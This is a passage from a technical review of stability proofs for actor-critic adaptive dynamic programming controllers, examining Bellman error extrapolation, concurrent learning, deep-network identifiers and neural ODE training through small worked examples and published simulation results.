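The k₁ term uses the current state. The k₂ term uses N states xᵢ that the designer chooses, and the learner evaluates the Bellman error at these states with its model. The gains k₁, k₂ and ν are positive constants.

When the error form of δ is substituted into dL/dt, the k₁ term contributes −k₁(σᵀc̃)²/s, which is never positive. Unlike the convergence of temporal-difference learning, this holds for every data distribution, because σ is the full derivative of δ with respect to c, so the critic does gradient descent on δ² itself. The critic can do this from single samples because the system is deterministic.

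The same contribution is zero whenever c̃ is perpendicular to σ, and it fades as the state settles. The k₂ term makes up for this if the chosen states cover every direction in weight space, because it then lowers dL/dt by at least k₂μ|c̃|², where μ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of σᵢσᵢᵀ/sᵢ². Without the k₂ term, dL/dt would have no steadily negative term in the critic's error, and the proof would again need persistence of excitation along the trajectory.

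Dividing by s limits the length of σ/s to 1/(2√(νΓ)), however large the state or the actor's weights become. With ν = Γ = 1, the limit is ½. Without this normalisation, σ would multiply several of the terms that the gain has to outweigh in the proof. Since σ grows with the state and the actor's weights, no fixed gain could outweigh those terms everywhere.

The learning rates also change:

dΓ/dt = βΓ − k₁Γσσᵀ Γ/s² − k₂ · (average of Γσᵢσᵢᵀ Γ/sᵢ²)

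The critic's learning rates, Γ, fall in directions that the data have already covered, as in recursive least squares, and the forgetting rate β raises them again. Because L contains Γ⁻¹, falling learning rates add positive terms to dL/dt. These terms cancel at most half of the decay from the critic update, leaving at least ½k₂μ|c̃|². Forgetting keeps Γ from shrinking towards zero, which would leave the critic hardly able to respond to new data. But without an upper limit, it could also make Γ grow exponentially while the data are uninformative. L would then give almost no weight to the critic's error c̃, so a bound on L would no longer keep that error small. Makumi and colleagues therefore stop adapting Γ when it reaches a preset lower or upper limit.

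### The actor update

The actor follows

da/dt = −k₃(a − c) − k₄a + ¼k₁Ga(σᵀc)/s + ¼k₂ · (average of Gᵢa(σᵢᵀc)/sᵢ)

The k₁ product is the term that Vamvoudakis and Lewis introduced, in the modern notation. The k₂ product is its counterpart at the chosen states, which later designs added together with the k₂ term of the critic. The critic's update multiplies δ by σᵀc̃, and δ contains ¼ãᵀGã, so dL/dt contains

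+¼k₁(σᵀc̃)(ãᵀGã)/s

This expression is cubic in the weight errors and can have either sign. The decay terms are quadratic, so the cubic expression could exceed them when the errors are large enough. The k₁ product in the actor's update cancels it by contributing the same expression with a minus sign. The k₂ product does the same for the chosen states. A proof without these products could still work for critic errors below some limit, but the actor's gains would have to grow with that limit.

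The learner cannot compute ã and c̃, so the update has to use a = w − ã and c = w − c̃ instead. Multiplying these out gives the cancelling term and three others that contain the ideal weights w. The proof can outweigh these three terms only if it assumes a known bound w̄ on the length of w.

The k₃ term pulls the actor towards the critic. Because a − c equals c̃ − ã, it contributes −k₃|ã|² + k₃ãᵀc̃. The first part is decay that helps outweigh the growth term 6ãx² from the state. The second part can be positive, so the critic's own decay has to outweigh it. Without the k₃ term, the critic would not affect the actor's update, and the actor would drift towards zero.

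The k₄ term is leakage. It contributes −k₄|ã|² + k₄ãᵀw, so it adds decay without linking the actor's error to the critic's. Without it, k₃ would have to supply all the actor's decay, which would also strengthen the coupling k₃ãᵀc̃. But leakage pulls the actor's weights towards zero even when they are already ideal.

The extra terms that make the proof work keep the policy slightly away from the optimum, as the small system shows. Suppose there is a single chosen state x₁ = 1, Γ and ν are held at 1, and k₂ = 1, k₃ = 10 and k₄ = 0.1. The model is exact and the features represent V* perfectly. Starting from a = c = 2, the state goes to zero and the weights settle at c ≈ 3.015 and a ≈ 2.77. Without the product terms, the actor would settle at 2.97, and without leakage as well, it would reach 3. In this example, the control cost under u = −2.77x is only about half a percent higher than under the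 optimal policy.

### What the theorem guarantees

After bounding all the remaining terms, Makumi and colleagues arrive at

dL/dt ≤ −q(|x|) − (k₂μ/6)|c̃|² − ((k₃ + k₄)/8)|ã|² + l

where q is a lower bound on the cost of the state, 3x² in the small system, and l is a positive constant. When the state or the weight errors are large enough, the negative terms outweigh l and L falls. The theorem concludes that the state, the critic's error and the actor's error are all uniformly ultimately bounded (UUB), and that the policy converges to a neighbourhood of the optimal one.

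Two of the conditions concern the gains. The actor's total gain must be large enough to outweigh what the product terms leave behind:

k₃ + k₄ > (k₁ + k₂)w̄Ḡ/√(νΓ)

Here Ḡ is the largest value of G on the operating region and Γ stands for its lower limit. The second inequality requires μ to exceed 3k₃/k₂ plus a term that shrinks as k₃ + k₄ grows. A larger k₃ makes the first inequality easier to satisfy but the second harder. The gains in the example above violate the second inequality, because 3k₃/k₂ is 30 while μ cannot exceed 0.25. The learner still works in that example, which is possible because the inequalities are sufficient but not necessary.

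A designer who wants to satisfy both inequalities will tend to rely on leakage, but leakage alone adds ½k₄w̄² to l. If leakage supplies most of the actor's gain, |ã| can reach about 2w̄ before the inequality for dL/dt guarantees any decay. In the small system, with w̄ = 3, that range runs from a = −3 to a = 9 and includes a = 0, which means no control. The theorem's "neighbourhood of the optimal policy" can therefore include policies that let the system diverge.

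Even when the features are perfect, l does not vanish, because the approximation errors drop out but the leakage part stays. Another part of l comes from the growth term 6ãx². The proof replaces x² in this term with its largest value on the operating region, so the term no longer shrinks as the state approaches the target. The theorem therefore guarantees convergence only to a ball around the target, although in the example the state converges to zero.

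The remaining conditions are that l is small compared with the radius r of the ball in which the analysis holds, and that the initial state and weight errors lie in a suitably smaller ball. In the version by Kamalapurkar and colleagues, the required gains depend on the initial errors, so a learner that starts further from the ideal weights needs higher gains.

The limit on the initial errors rules out a serious failure. The equation p² − 2p − 3 = 0 for the small system's value function has a second root, p = −1. At a = c = −1 the Bellman error is zero at every state, but the policy is u = x and the real system obeys dx/dt = 2x, so its state diverges. A learner with the gains above that starts at a = c = 0 settles close to a = c = −1. Meanwhile, its regressor at the chosen state stays between 2 and 4, so μ stays positive, and its Bellman error tends to zero. An engineer who monitored only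 μ and the Bellman error would see nothing wrong. The critic's negative sign would reveal the problem, because the total of an always-positive cost cannot be negative.

### Evaluating the Bellman error at chosen states

The k₂ terms use Bellman error extrapolation, which Kamalapurkar and colleagues described in 2013 and developed in a 2016 paper that Makumi and colleagues cite as their source. A learner that uses only data from its own trajectory has to bring the system near the target to learn the value function there, and then needs a probing signal to keep the data informative.

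A learner with a model can evaluate the Bellman error at a state without visiting it. It inserts the state into its model, policy and critic and computes the result. In the small system under the optimal policy, the regressor −4x² goes to zero along the trajectory, but at a chosen state x₁ = 1 it stays at −4 regardless of the system's actual state. With L weights, the learner needs at least L chosen states whose regressors are linearly independent. Kamalapurkar and colleagues recommend many more, spread around the target, and Makumi and colleagues use 100 for three weights.

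The technique depends on a model of the drift. The Bellman error can be computed without one, for example by integrating the cost over a short stretch of the actual trajectory or by estimating the derivative of the state. *Model-based reinforcement learning for infinite-horizon approximate optimal tracking* (2015) notes that both methods work only along the trajectory. Simulating experience away from that trajectory requires an identifier that learns the dynamics.

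Part of the need for excitation therefore moves from the critic to the identifier. Kamalapurkar and colleagues assume that the drift is a weighted sum of known functions with unknown weights. Their identifier stores past states and inputs, estimates the derivatives of the stored states by numerical smoothing, and keeps using these records as it learns. The model's errors shrink exponentially once the records contain information about every unknown weight. In the small system, one record away from x = 0 is enough, because dx/dt − u = mx then determines m. The system therefore has to be excited only for a limited time. This argument requires a model that is linear in its weights, and a deep identifier is not linear in its weights.

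The extrapolation condition on the chosen states is easier to check than persistence of excitation. *Safety aware model-based reinforcement learning for optimal control* (2021) notes that a designer usually cannot verify persistence of excitation, even during operation. A designer cannot guarantee the extrapolation condition in advance either, because σᵢ depends on the current model and actor, but the learner can check it by computing the smallest eigenvalue as it runs. Later designs, including *Safe Output-Feedback Adaptive Optimal Control of Affine Nonlinear Systems* (2025) and *Safe Adaptive Feedback Control via Barrier States* (2026), rely on extrapolation for the same reason.

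The theorem requires μ to be a lower bound for all future times, but the learner can apply the eigenvalue test only to the present and past. Even if the eigenvalue is positive now, the regressors may no longer cover every direction under a later policy.

In the small system, this happens at a = 1, where the regressor 2(1 − a)xᵢ² is zero for every chosen state xᵢ, so adding more states does not help. An actor that starts below 1 must pass through this value to reach 3. In any linear system whose critic uses all quadratic features, the eigenvalue also reaches zero when the modelled closed loop changes from unstable to stable. If learning is to end at a stabilising policy, the assumption in effect requires a starting policy that already stabilises the model, much as policy iteration does.

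The test also cannot detect a wrong model. With the identifier stuck at m = −2 and the actor at a = 0.65, the regressor at x₁ = 1 is about −5.3 and the eigenvalue is positive, so the test is passed. The chosen states then give the critic plenty of information about the identifier's model, which does not match the real system.

The designer fixes the states on which the critic learns, so the critic still gets data about the rest of the operating region even if the distribution of states visited by the aircraft shifts. If the aircraft itself changes, however, the simulated data reflect its old dynamics until the identifier has corrected the model.

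### Reusing recorded data

Training the critic on stored measurements can also relax the persistence of excitation condition. Vamvoudakis, Miranda and Hespanha, in *Asymptotically-Stable Adaptive-Optimal Control Algorithm with Saturating Actuators and Relaxed Persistence of Excitation*, do this for systems with known dynamics and bounded control inputs. They train the critic by gradient descent on the sum of the squared Bellman error at the current time and the squared errors at stored times. They recompute the error for each stored state and input with the critic's current weights.

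The stored regressors must include as many linearly independent vectors as there are weights. A stored regressor depends on a recorded input, so unlike the regressors at chosen states, it does not change when the actor does. Therefore, once the smallest eigenvalue for the stored data is positive, it stays positive, and the learner can stop recording. This removes the difficulty of guaranteeing the eigenvalue condition for all future times.

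Vamvoudakis and colleagues tested the method on a Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear example with two states, and limited the control input to ±0.1. The data store was empty at the start, so they probed the system, but only for the first second. The critic's weights settled after about 5 seconds. Without stored data, the weights took about 20 seconds to reach the same values under strong probing, which lasted 40 seconds, and got stuck at different values under weak probing. This is good evidence that stored data speed up learning, but weaker evidence that the method finds the optimum. Nobody has a closed formula for the optimal policy with this input limit, and the researchers took the proposed method's final weights as correct when they compared the runs.

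The stored inputs also create a difficulty in the proof. Its error equation treats each stored input as if it were optimal, so it lacks the term ¼ãᵀGã, which accounts for the difference between the input that the controller applied and the optimal one. Suppose that the small system's store contains one measurement, x = 1 and u = −2, from the policy u = −2x. Setting the Bellman error to zero gives

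−2c + 3 + 4 = 0

so c = 3.5. This is the cost of the old policy and not the optimal cost. An actor that follows this critic ends at u = −3.5x. That amounts to a single step of policy iteration, after which learning stops, because the stored measurement never changes and the current data fade out.

A poor measurement can do more damage. A stored measurement with x = 1 and u = 0 pulls the critic towards −1.5, and an actor that followed the critic would destabilise the system. The learner could avoid this by replacing each stored input with the one its current actor would choose. Since the dynamics are known, this would be Bellman error extrapolation at states the system has already visited, and the regressors would again depend on the actor.

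Vamvoudakis and colleagues also want to remove the constant l, so that the state and the weight errors converge to zero and do not merely enter a ball. They add a robustifying term to the control input, meant to counteract the effect of the approximation errors. For a single input it is

−B|x|²/(A + |x|²)

with positive constants A and B. The proof requires B|x|² to exceed a positive expression at every state in the operating region, which contains the target x = 0. At the target the left side is zero, so no finite B satisfies the condition. A designer could satisfy it outside a small ball around the target, with a larger B for a smaller ball, but then the condition says nothing about what happens inside the ball.

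The direction of the term is a further problem. It has the same sign on both sides of the target, so it pushes the state towards the target from one side and away from it on the other. Added to the optimal policy of the small system with A = 1 and B = 10, it gives

dx/dt = −2x − 10x²/(1 + x²)

A deviation that starts at x = −1 then grows to about −4.8 and stays there, whereas without the robustifying term it would return to zero. The published argument therefore does not establish asymptotic stability for the learning controller.

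## What changes in the proof when the networks are deep?

In the previous section's proofs, the learner's error was a known regressor multiplied by an unknown weight error, plus terms that the update rules could cancel or outweigh. That form requires networks that are linear in their weights. A deep network is not linear in its weights, because its inner-layer weights act through the activation functions of later layers. Researchers adapt the proof by using a Taylor expansion in the weights. The expansion leaves a remainder, so the proof holds only while the weights are close enough to a set of ideal weights.

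### Two weights in place of one

Take the small system dx/dt = x + u again and replace the identifier mx by w₁w₀x, a network with two layers and one weight in each. Hart, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *System Identification and Control Using Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks without Persistent Excitation*, use the same network as an example. The true drift is x, so the product w₁w₀ should be 1. Let the ideal weights be w₀ = w₁ = 1, and write w̃₀ = 1 − w₀ and w̃₁ = 1 − w₁ for the errors. The model error is then

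x − w₁w₀x = x(w₁w̃₀ + w₀w̃₁) + xw̃₀w̃₁

The factors w₁x and w₀x are known, so the first part has the familiar form of a regressor times a weight error. The last term is a product of two unknown errors, and no choice of regressor removes it.

For a network Φ(x, θ) with many layers, whose weights form one long vector θ, the corresponding expansion is

Φ(x, θ*) − Φ(x, θ) = Φ′(x, θ)θ̃ + R, with |R| ≤ ρ|θ̃|²

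Here θ* contains the ideal weights and θ̃ = θ* − θ. The Jacobian Φ′ is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to all its weights. The learner can compute it at the current weights by backpropagation. The remainder R is unknown because it depends on θ*, but a proof can use a bound on it. The factor ρ depends on the network's second derivatives. *Simultaneous Online System Identification and Control* (Patil, Griffis and colleagues, 2023) therefore assumes activation functions with bounded first and second derivatives. The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) satisfies this assumption, but the popular rectified linear unit doesn't, because it has a kink at zero.

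### Following a path without learning the model

Tracking control is the simplest use of this expansion, because the controller only has to follow a given path and doesn't have to do so optimally. In 2022, Patil, Le, Greene and Dixon published update rules for all layers of a deep network in this setting. The rules multiply the transposed Jacobian by the tracking error.

In the small system, suppose the path is x = 0. The controller u = −w₁w₀x − kx cancels the modelled drift and adds feedback with gain k. The update rules are

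dw₀/dt = w₁x² and dw₁/dt = w₀x²

With V = ½x² + ½w̃₀² + ½w̃₁², the regressor terms cancel and leave

dV/dt = −(k − w̃₀w̃₁)x²

With a single-weight identifier mx and dm/dt = x², the same calculation gives dV/dt = −kx², so V never rises, whatever the initial error. With two layers, V falls only while w̃₀w̃₁ is below k. Since w̃₀w̃₁ can never exceed V, it is enough for V to start below k. The theorem is now local because it covers only small initial errors, though a larger feedback gain k enlarges the region.

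Outside that region, the controller can fail. If k = 0.5 and both weights start at zero, the Jacobian is zero, so the weights never change, and the deviation follows dx/dt = 0.5x and doubles every 1.4 seconds. With the single-weight identifier, starting from m = 0 and a deviation of 0.1, the deviation peaks at about 0.5 and returns to zero.

If both weights start at 0.01 instead, the deviation peaks at about 1.9 but does return to zero. The product w₁w₀ ends near 5.5, although the correct value is 1. The tracking error drives the updates, so learning stops once this error is zero, even if the model is wrong.

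A tracking controller can tolerate a wrong model because the feedback −kx compensates for the error. ADP depends much more on the model, because the critic learns from the model's predictions at states the system hasn't visited. Patil and colleagues point out that the earlier all-layer rules don't guarantee identification. They add a prediction error, the difference between the actual drift and the network's output, to the update.

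Computing that difference requires dx/dt, because the drift f(x) equals dx/dt − g(x)u, and sensors rarely measure dx/dt. When a model is linear in its weights, a designer can pass both sides of the equation through a low-pass filter, which removes the derivative and leaves the weights as common factors. The weights of nested layers can't be factored out this way, so Patil and colleagues estimate the derivative with an observer, a small auxiliary system that runs alongside the real one.

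### The deep identifier

Makumi and colleagues brought this approach into ADP. Their observer produces an estimate x̂ of the state and an estimate f̂ of the current drift:

dx̂/dt = f̂ + g(x)u + α₁x̃

df̂/dt = x̃ + k_f(dx̃/dt + α₁x̃) + β_f sgn(x̃)

where x̃ = x − x̂ and α₁, k_f and β_f are positive gains. The second equation contains the unknown derivative dx̃/dt, but integrating it over time leaves only x̃, which the learner knows. The sign term lets the observer reject a changing drift more exactly than proportional feedback can.

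The observer gives the drift only at the current state. The network stores what the observer finds and can be evaluated anywhere. Its weights follow

dθ/dt = Γ(Φ′ᵀE − kθ), where E = f̂ − Φ(x, θ)

Here k is the leakage gain, and Γ is the matrix of learning rates, updated by a least-squares rule with forgetting much like the critic's. The Taylor expansion turns the error signal E into the sum of Φ′θ̃, the Taylor remainder, the network's approximation error, and the observer's error.

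The Lyapunov function adds up the squared observer errors, the weight error θ̃ᵀΓ⁻¹θ̃/2 and a non-negative term that takes care of the sign function. Makumi and colleagues show that its derivative is at most −λ|z|² + C, where z collects all these errors and

C = ½(γ₂γ₁² + kθ̄²) and λ ≤ ½(k + β₁) − γ₂

The constant γ₁ bounds the remainder and the approximation error together, γ₂ bounds the Jacobian, and θ̄ bounds the ideal weights. If the Jacobian is persistently exciting, β₁ is the decay that forgetting provides; otherwise, β₁ is zero. By the theorem, the observer and weight errors are uniformly ultimately bounded (UUB).

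The bounds γ₁ and γ₂ hold only while z stays inside a ball of some radius χ. A larger ball admits larger initial errors, but the remainder grows with χ², and its contribution to C grows at least as fast as χ⁴. Stronger leakage can offset this growth because it raises λ, but it also adds to C. Without persistent excitation, λ is below k/2 and C is at least kθ̄²/2, so C/λ exceeds θ̄² and the guaranteed bound on the final error is larger than θ̄. A network whose weights are all zero already has a weight error of at most θ̄, so in this case the theorem does not guarantee that learning improves on it.

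The gain condition is also hard to meet without excitation. In the fully connected network that Makumi and colleagues describe, changing an output bias changes the output by the same amount, so γ₂ is at least 1 and k must exceed 2. Their simulation uses k = 0.001, so nearly all the required decay would have to come from persistent excitation.

Persistent excitation is hard to satisfy with a deep network. The seven-layer identifier has more than 300 weights but only two outputs, so at any instant the data carry information about at most two directions in weight space. The state has to keep moving so that these directions span weight space over time. Once the state and the weights settle, the Jacobian is nearly constant and the condition fails.

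The proof has another gap. The observer analysis assumes that the drift's first and second time derivatives stay bounded, which requires a bounded state. But this theorem doesn't bound the state, because z contains only observer and weight errors. That bound comes from the separate actor-critic theorem, whose proof omits the model error. Once that error is included, each theorem depends on the other's conclusion. A single Lyapunov function for the whole system would probably remove this circularity. Hart and colleagues use one for tracking and show that the combined errors can't leave the region where the bounds hold.

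### The 2025 simulation

Makumi and colleagues tested their deep identifier, which adapts all layers, on a nonlinear system with two state variables, started at (−5, 5). The baseline was a deep network that adapted its output layer continuously and retrained its inner layers once during the run. The root-mean-square error of the learned drift was 2.407 with the identifier and 4.800 with the baseline. The state settled after about 3 seconds with the identifier and 7 with the baseline. In another simulation, with a cubic term in the drift, the deep identifier's error converged within 2 seconds, while a single-layer network's took about 6.

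These results support continuous adaptation of all layers, but they come from one starting point per system and are weak evidence of the model's accuracy away from the trajectory. The true drift has a magnitude of about 10.6 at the starting point and is zero at the target. When the state settles, the network only has to output nearly zero there for the error along the trajectory to become small. For ADP, the error at the 100 chosen states where the critic learns would be more informative.

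Only the identifier is deep in this design. The simulation tests it with a critic that can represent the system's optimal value function exactly, because that function, ½x₁² + x₂², is a combination of the critic's three quadratic features.

### Which weights are the ideal ones?

Hart and colleagues use the two-weight network to show that more than one pair of weights can be exact. Every pair with w₁w₀ = 1 gives the exact drift, so (4, 0.25) is as good as (1, 1). This matters for the proof because the Lyapunov function measures the distance to one particular pair. If gradient descent on the squared model error starts at w₀ = 4 and w₁ = 0.3, it corrects the product from 1.2 to 1, but the distance from (1, 1) rises slightly, from 3.08 to 3.09. If it starts at (−0.5, −0.5), it reaches (−1, −1), another exact model, and the distance rises from 2.1 to 2.8. Learning succeeds in both cases, but a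 proof that requires the distance to shrink doesn't cover them.

Hart and colleagues try to make the ideal weights unique. They add a penalty σ|θ|² to the squared model error and define θ* as the minimum of the total over a bounded, convex set of weights. Patil and colleagues assume in addition that this total is strictly convex over the set, which rules out a second minimum. With data at x = 1, the total for the two-weight network is

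(1 − w₁w₀)² + σ(w₀² + w₁²)

For σ below 1, the objective has two minima, at w₀ = w₁ = √(1 − σ) and w₀ = w₁ = −√(1 − σ). It is convex around zero only if σ is at least 1, and its minimum is then at w₀ = w₁ = 0, where the model predicts no drift.

The same thing happens in any tanh network if the set of allowed weights is a ball around zero. Reversing the signs of all weights into and out of one hidden neuron changes neither the output nor the penalty. A unique minimum must therefore be unaffected by the reversal, which is possible only if all these weights are zero. Since this applies to every hidden neuron, the ideal network would be a constant. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that strict convexity isn't a general property of deep networks. Hart and colleagues also offer a weaker condition, that θ* is the only minimum in its own neighbourhood. This avoids the contradiction but requires the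 learner to start near one particular minimum.

### Recorded data for every layer

Hart and colleagues extend concurrent learning, the reuse of stored measurements, from the output layer to all layers. The learner stores states, inputs and estimated accelerations, but only after its observer has settled, since early estimates would corrupt the stored data. At every update, it uses the current weights to recompute the network's error and Jacobian at the stored states. It then adjusts the weights using these errors and the tracking error, with leakage and a projection that keeps the weights inside the allowed set.

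With a linear model, a limited period of excitation is enough because the stored regressors don't change. For a deep network, the regressor is the Jacobian, which depends on the weights. Hart and colleagues therefore assume that from some time onwards, the smallest eigenvalue of

Σ Φ′(xᵢ, θ)ᵀΦ′(xᵢ, θ), with the sum over the stored states xᵢ,

stays above a positive constant. As with the critic's chosen states, the learner can check this condition only up to the present. In the two-weight network it fails for all weights. The Jacobian at xᵢ is xᵢ(w₁, w₀), so all stored states give information about the same direction, and no amount of data makes the smallest eigenvalue positive.

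Hart and colleagues' theorem bounds the tracking error and the weight error together if both start inside a region whose size depends on the gains and the remainder. The final bound depends on the initial conditions, because these affect which data the learner stores, so they claim ultimate boundedness rather than uniform ultimate boundedness.

The update can compute the stored errors from the network's output or from Φ′θ, the linear approximation of that output around the current weights. The linear version leaves an extra remainder that doesn't vanish when the weights are correct. In the two-weight network, Φ′θ is 2w₁w₀x, so without leakage the stored-data term would settle at w₁w₀ = 0.5, half the correct drift. In the simulations, the version that uses the network's output identified the dynamics better in three of four cases.

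The simulations covered two systems and two paths, with the 2022 tracking rules as the baseline. For the first system on a circular path, the better version reduced the error of the learned dynamics from 1.562 to 0.412 but barely changed the tracking error, which went from 0.0146 to 0.0144 radians. Across all cases, the error of the learned dynamics fell by 40 to 74 percent. It fell by 59 to 75 percent at 100 random states away from the path, which is better evidence for ADP.

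The simulations don't test the theorem's claim about limited excitation. The learner stored only the last 200 measurements, or 2 seconds of data, so it continually needed new excitation. Hart and colleagues also added an artificial signal to the weight updates to encourage exploration. On the circular path, the data satisfied the eigenvalue condition at least once, but the theorem requires it to hold from some time onwards. On the other path, one version never satisfied the condition and still improved on the baseline.

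### Comparing trajectories to avoid derivatives

An observer that estimates derivatives amplifies measurement noise. The alternative is to have the model predict a short stretch of the trajectory and compare the prediction with the measured states. Machine-learning researchers use this method to train neural ordinary differential equations (neural ODEs), which are networks that describe how a state changes. But the weights affect the prediction at every step of the simulation, so the gradient of the prediction error doesn't have the regressor form that Lyapunov proofs need.

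Patil (2026), in *Neural ODEs Meet Concurrent Learning*, shows that the form can be recovered. For a window of length T, the negative gradient of the squared trajectory error equals

Hθ̃ + η, with |η| ≤ b₁|θ̃|² + b₂|θ̃| + b₃

The matrix H is positive semidefinite, so the term Hθ̃ reduces the weight error or leaves it unchanged. The constants b₁, b₂ and b₃ shrink to zero as the window length does, and can grow exponentially for long windows.

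The window length matters even in the small system with the single-weight identifier mx. With m = −2, the model predicts that the uncontrolled state starting at x = 1 will be e^(−2τ) after a time τ, while the measured state is e^τ. The prediction error is −3W, where 3 is the weight error and W = (e^τ − e^(−2τ))/3. The actual gradient multiplies the prediction error by S = τe^(−2τ), the sensitivity of the prediction to m. At τ = 0.05 seconds, W is 0.049 and S is 0.045, so the gradient is close to its ideal form. At 2 seconds, W is 2.46 but S is only 0.037, so learning almost stops although the prediction is badly wrong.

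Short windows have the opposite problem, because H shrinks with the cube of the window length. Patil's method, NODE-CL, stores many 0.05-second segments and rescales the gradient with a Gauss-Newton matrix computed from the sensitivities S. It admits a new segment only if that segment adds information about poorly covered directions. The theorem bounds the weight error if the leakage outweighs the remainder terms.

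This theorem covers only the weights. Patil assumes that the state stays bounded, and in the experiments a stabilising feedback keeps it bounded. Without excitation, the theorem has the same weakness as the one by Makumi and colleagues. For a related method that uses derivative estimates, Patil calculates that the guaranteed error without excitation is more than twice the largest allowed size of the ideal weights, and more than six times that size for the gains in one set of tests. The projection that keeps the weights in the allowed set already bounds the error at about twice the largest allowed size.

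Patil gives a more useful guarantee for that related method. Even without excitation, the time average of (Φ′θ̃)² along the trajectory is bounded. To first order, (Φ′θ̃)² is the model's squared error at the states the system visits, so the learned function can be accurate there even if many weights are wrong. In a test with a known target network, the weight error in the well-excited directions fell to 27 percent of its initial value, while the total weight error remained near 80 percent.

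This guarantee is only partly sufficient for ADP, because it supports a critic that learns along the trajectory but does not cover the model at states chosen off it.

Patil compared the methods on four simulated machines from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of control tasks. The machines were a pendulum, a cart with a pole, a two-link acrobot and a two-joint arm called the reacher. Each learner received 60 seconds of data. The table gives the median error over five random seeds for predictions one second ahead, in units of the state's standard deviation. In each cell, the left value is for clean measurements and the right value is for noisy velocity measurements.

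| Machine | Untrained model | Stored derivative estimates, least squares | Stored segments, Adam optimiser | Stored segments, NODE-CL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.16 | 0.195 / 1.642 | 0.183 / 0.141 | 0.035 / 0.038 |
| Cart and pole | 2.08 | 0.251 / 1.984 | 0.311 / 0.741 | 0.381 / 0.302 |
| Acrobot | 1.52 | 1.409 / 2.015 | 1.002 / 2.129 | 1.545 / 1.279 |
| Reacher | 1.71 | 0.064 / 0.215 | 0.077 / 0.088 | 0.069 / 0.075 |

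With clean measurements, NODE-CL is best only on the pendulum. On the cart and pole it is the worst of these three methods, and on the acrobot it does slightly worse than the untrained model. With noise, it has the lowest median error on every machine except the acrobot, where a learner without stored data does better, at 1.232. Part of this advantage may come from tuning, since Patil chose the observer's gain for clean data. At a higher noise level on the pendulum, the Adam optimiser does better than NODE-CL on the same segments, 0.18 against 0.23. On a fifth machine, a six-link swimmer with a 356-weight network, no method learns a useful model.

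The analysis applies to any smooth network whose Jacobian the learner can compute, but the networks in these tests have one hidden layer and 73 to 162 weights. Because they are nonlinear in their weights, they test the Taylor argument, but not for deep networks. Based on Patil's timings, NODE-CL on one processor core needs roughly 1.2 to 1.4 seconds of computing per second of simulated time for every machine except the pendulum, so an aircraft would need faster code or hardware.

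### Making the critic and the actor deep as well

A deep critic would bring the remainder into the Bellman error itself. Let the critic in the small system be c₁c₀x², with ideal weights c₀ = c₁ = √3 and errors c̃₀ and c̃₁, and keep the one-weight actor u = −ax. With an exact model, the Bellman error is

δ = −σ(c₁c̃₀ + c₀c̃₁) − σc̃₀c̃₁ + (3 − a)²x², where σ = 2(1 − a)x²

For a linear critic, the current-state term in the update contributed −k₁(σᵀc̃)²/s, which is never positive. Here it contributes

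−k₁σ²(c₁c̃₀ + c₀c̃₁)(c₁c̃₀ + c₀c̃₁ + c̃₀c̃₁)/s

The two brackets can have opposite signs when the errors are large, and the term then pushes the Lyapunov function up. In a general deep critic, the Bellman error depends on the slope of the value function along the motion, so the proof must bound how fast the remainder changes with the state as well as its size.

A deep actor complicates the link between the two networks. In the design of Makumi and colleagues, one term pulls the actor's weights towards the critic's, which makes sense because both have the same ideal values. But deep networks have many sets of ideal weights. Suppose the critic has settled at (−√3, −√3) and the actor, now u = −a₁a₀x, at (√3, √3). Both are exactly right, but the pull still moves the actor's weights in a straight line towards the critic's, through (0, 0), where the control input is zero. On the way, the product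 a₁a₀ drops below 1 and the system is temporarily unstable. A designer could avoid this by comparing the two networks' outputs instead of their weights, but would then have to derive the cancellations in the earlier proof again.

The product terms in the actor's update raise the same difficulty. The policy is linear in its weights, so these terms cancel a cubic expression exactly. With a deep actor, the cancellation would leave further remainder terms, which the gains would have to outweigh inside a limited region.

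### Learning in discrete steps

Controllers run on digital computers, so many designs update their weights in steps. Deep networks then need a limit on the learning rate that depends on the weights themselves. Take the two-weight identifier with data at x = 1 and equal weights w. One gradient step with learning rate α gives

w ← w + αw(1 − w²)

With α = 0.5, the weights converge to an exact model when they start at w = 2.2 but diverge when they start at w = 2.3. A one-weight identifier with the same learning rate halves its error at each step from any starting point. The two-weight network needs smaller steps when its weights are large, because its Jacobian grows with them. A fixed limit on the learning rate is therefore safe only if the weights are also limited.

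Yury Sokolov, Robert Kozma, Ludmilla Werbos and Paul Werbos published an analysis of this type in 2013 and revised it in 2015. It covers an actor and a critic that each have several layers, and its conditions are bounds on the learning rates.

Whether such a theorem also bounds the physical state depends on how its proof treats the stage cost, the cost of a single step. Some proofs assume that this cost never exceeds a fixed limit. If the cost is 3x² + u² and the limit is 300, then |x| is at most 10, so the proof already assumes a bounded state. Some tasks use a cost of 1 when the system fails and 0 otherwise, which is always bounded but places no limit on the state. In both cases the learning-rate conditions control only the weights. To prove that the state stays bounded, the analysis must also track the state, for example by including V*(x) in the Lyapunov function.

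## Does the guarantee hold in states the proof did not cover?

A Lyapunov proof for a learning controller covers only the operating region, where the designer has bounded the approximation errors. The Lyapunov function may rise outside that region, so the proof must also show that the system never leaves it.

Take again the small system with the drift x + x³/2, which the policy u = −3x turns into dx/dt = −2x + x³/2. Suppose the designer can bound the cubic term only for |x| up to 1.5. There it is at most 1.125|x|, so

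d(x²/2)/dt ≤ −2x² + 1.125x² = −0.875x² while |x| ≤ 1.5

This inequality does not cover a deviation of 1.6. The policy would bring the aircraft back from 1.6 but not from 2.1, and nobody could use the proof to distinguish the two cases.

### Is the argument circular?

Such a proof seems circular because the error bounds hold only if the state stays in the region, and the designer uses those bounds to show that it stays there.

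Suppose the state starts at 1.4 and first reaches 1.5 at time T. The error bounds hold until T, so x² decreases over that whole period, and the state cannot have risen from 1.4 to 1.5. This contradiction shows that the state never reaches 1.5, without assuming in advance that it stays bounded.

With several variables, the starting point also needs a margin, because a trajectory can move away from the target while the Lyapunov function V falls. For V = 0.5x₁² + 5x₂², a trajectory can move from (0, 3), where V = 45, to (9.4, 0), where V ≈ 44, with V falling all the way, although its distance from the target triples. The guarantee therefore covers a starting point only if the region covered by the proof contains every point with the same or lower V, and some starting points inside the region don't meet this condition.

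### How small the initial error must be

The identifier theorem of Makumi and colleagues shows what such a restriction amounts to. Its Lyapunov function V lies between λ₁|z|² and λ₂|z|², where z again collects the observer and weight errors. Solving dV/dt ≤ −λ₃|z|² + C, which holds while |z| ≤ χ, gives

|z(t)|² ≤ (λ₂/λ₁)|z(0)|² + λ₂C/(λ₁λ₃)

The right-hand side must not exceed χ², which requires

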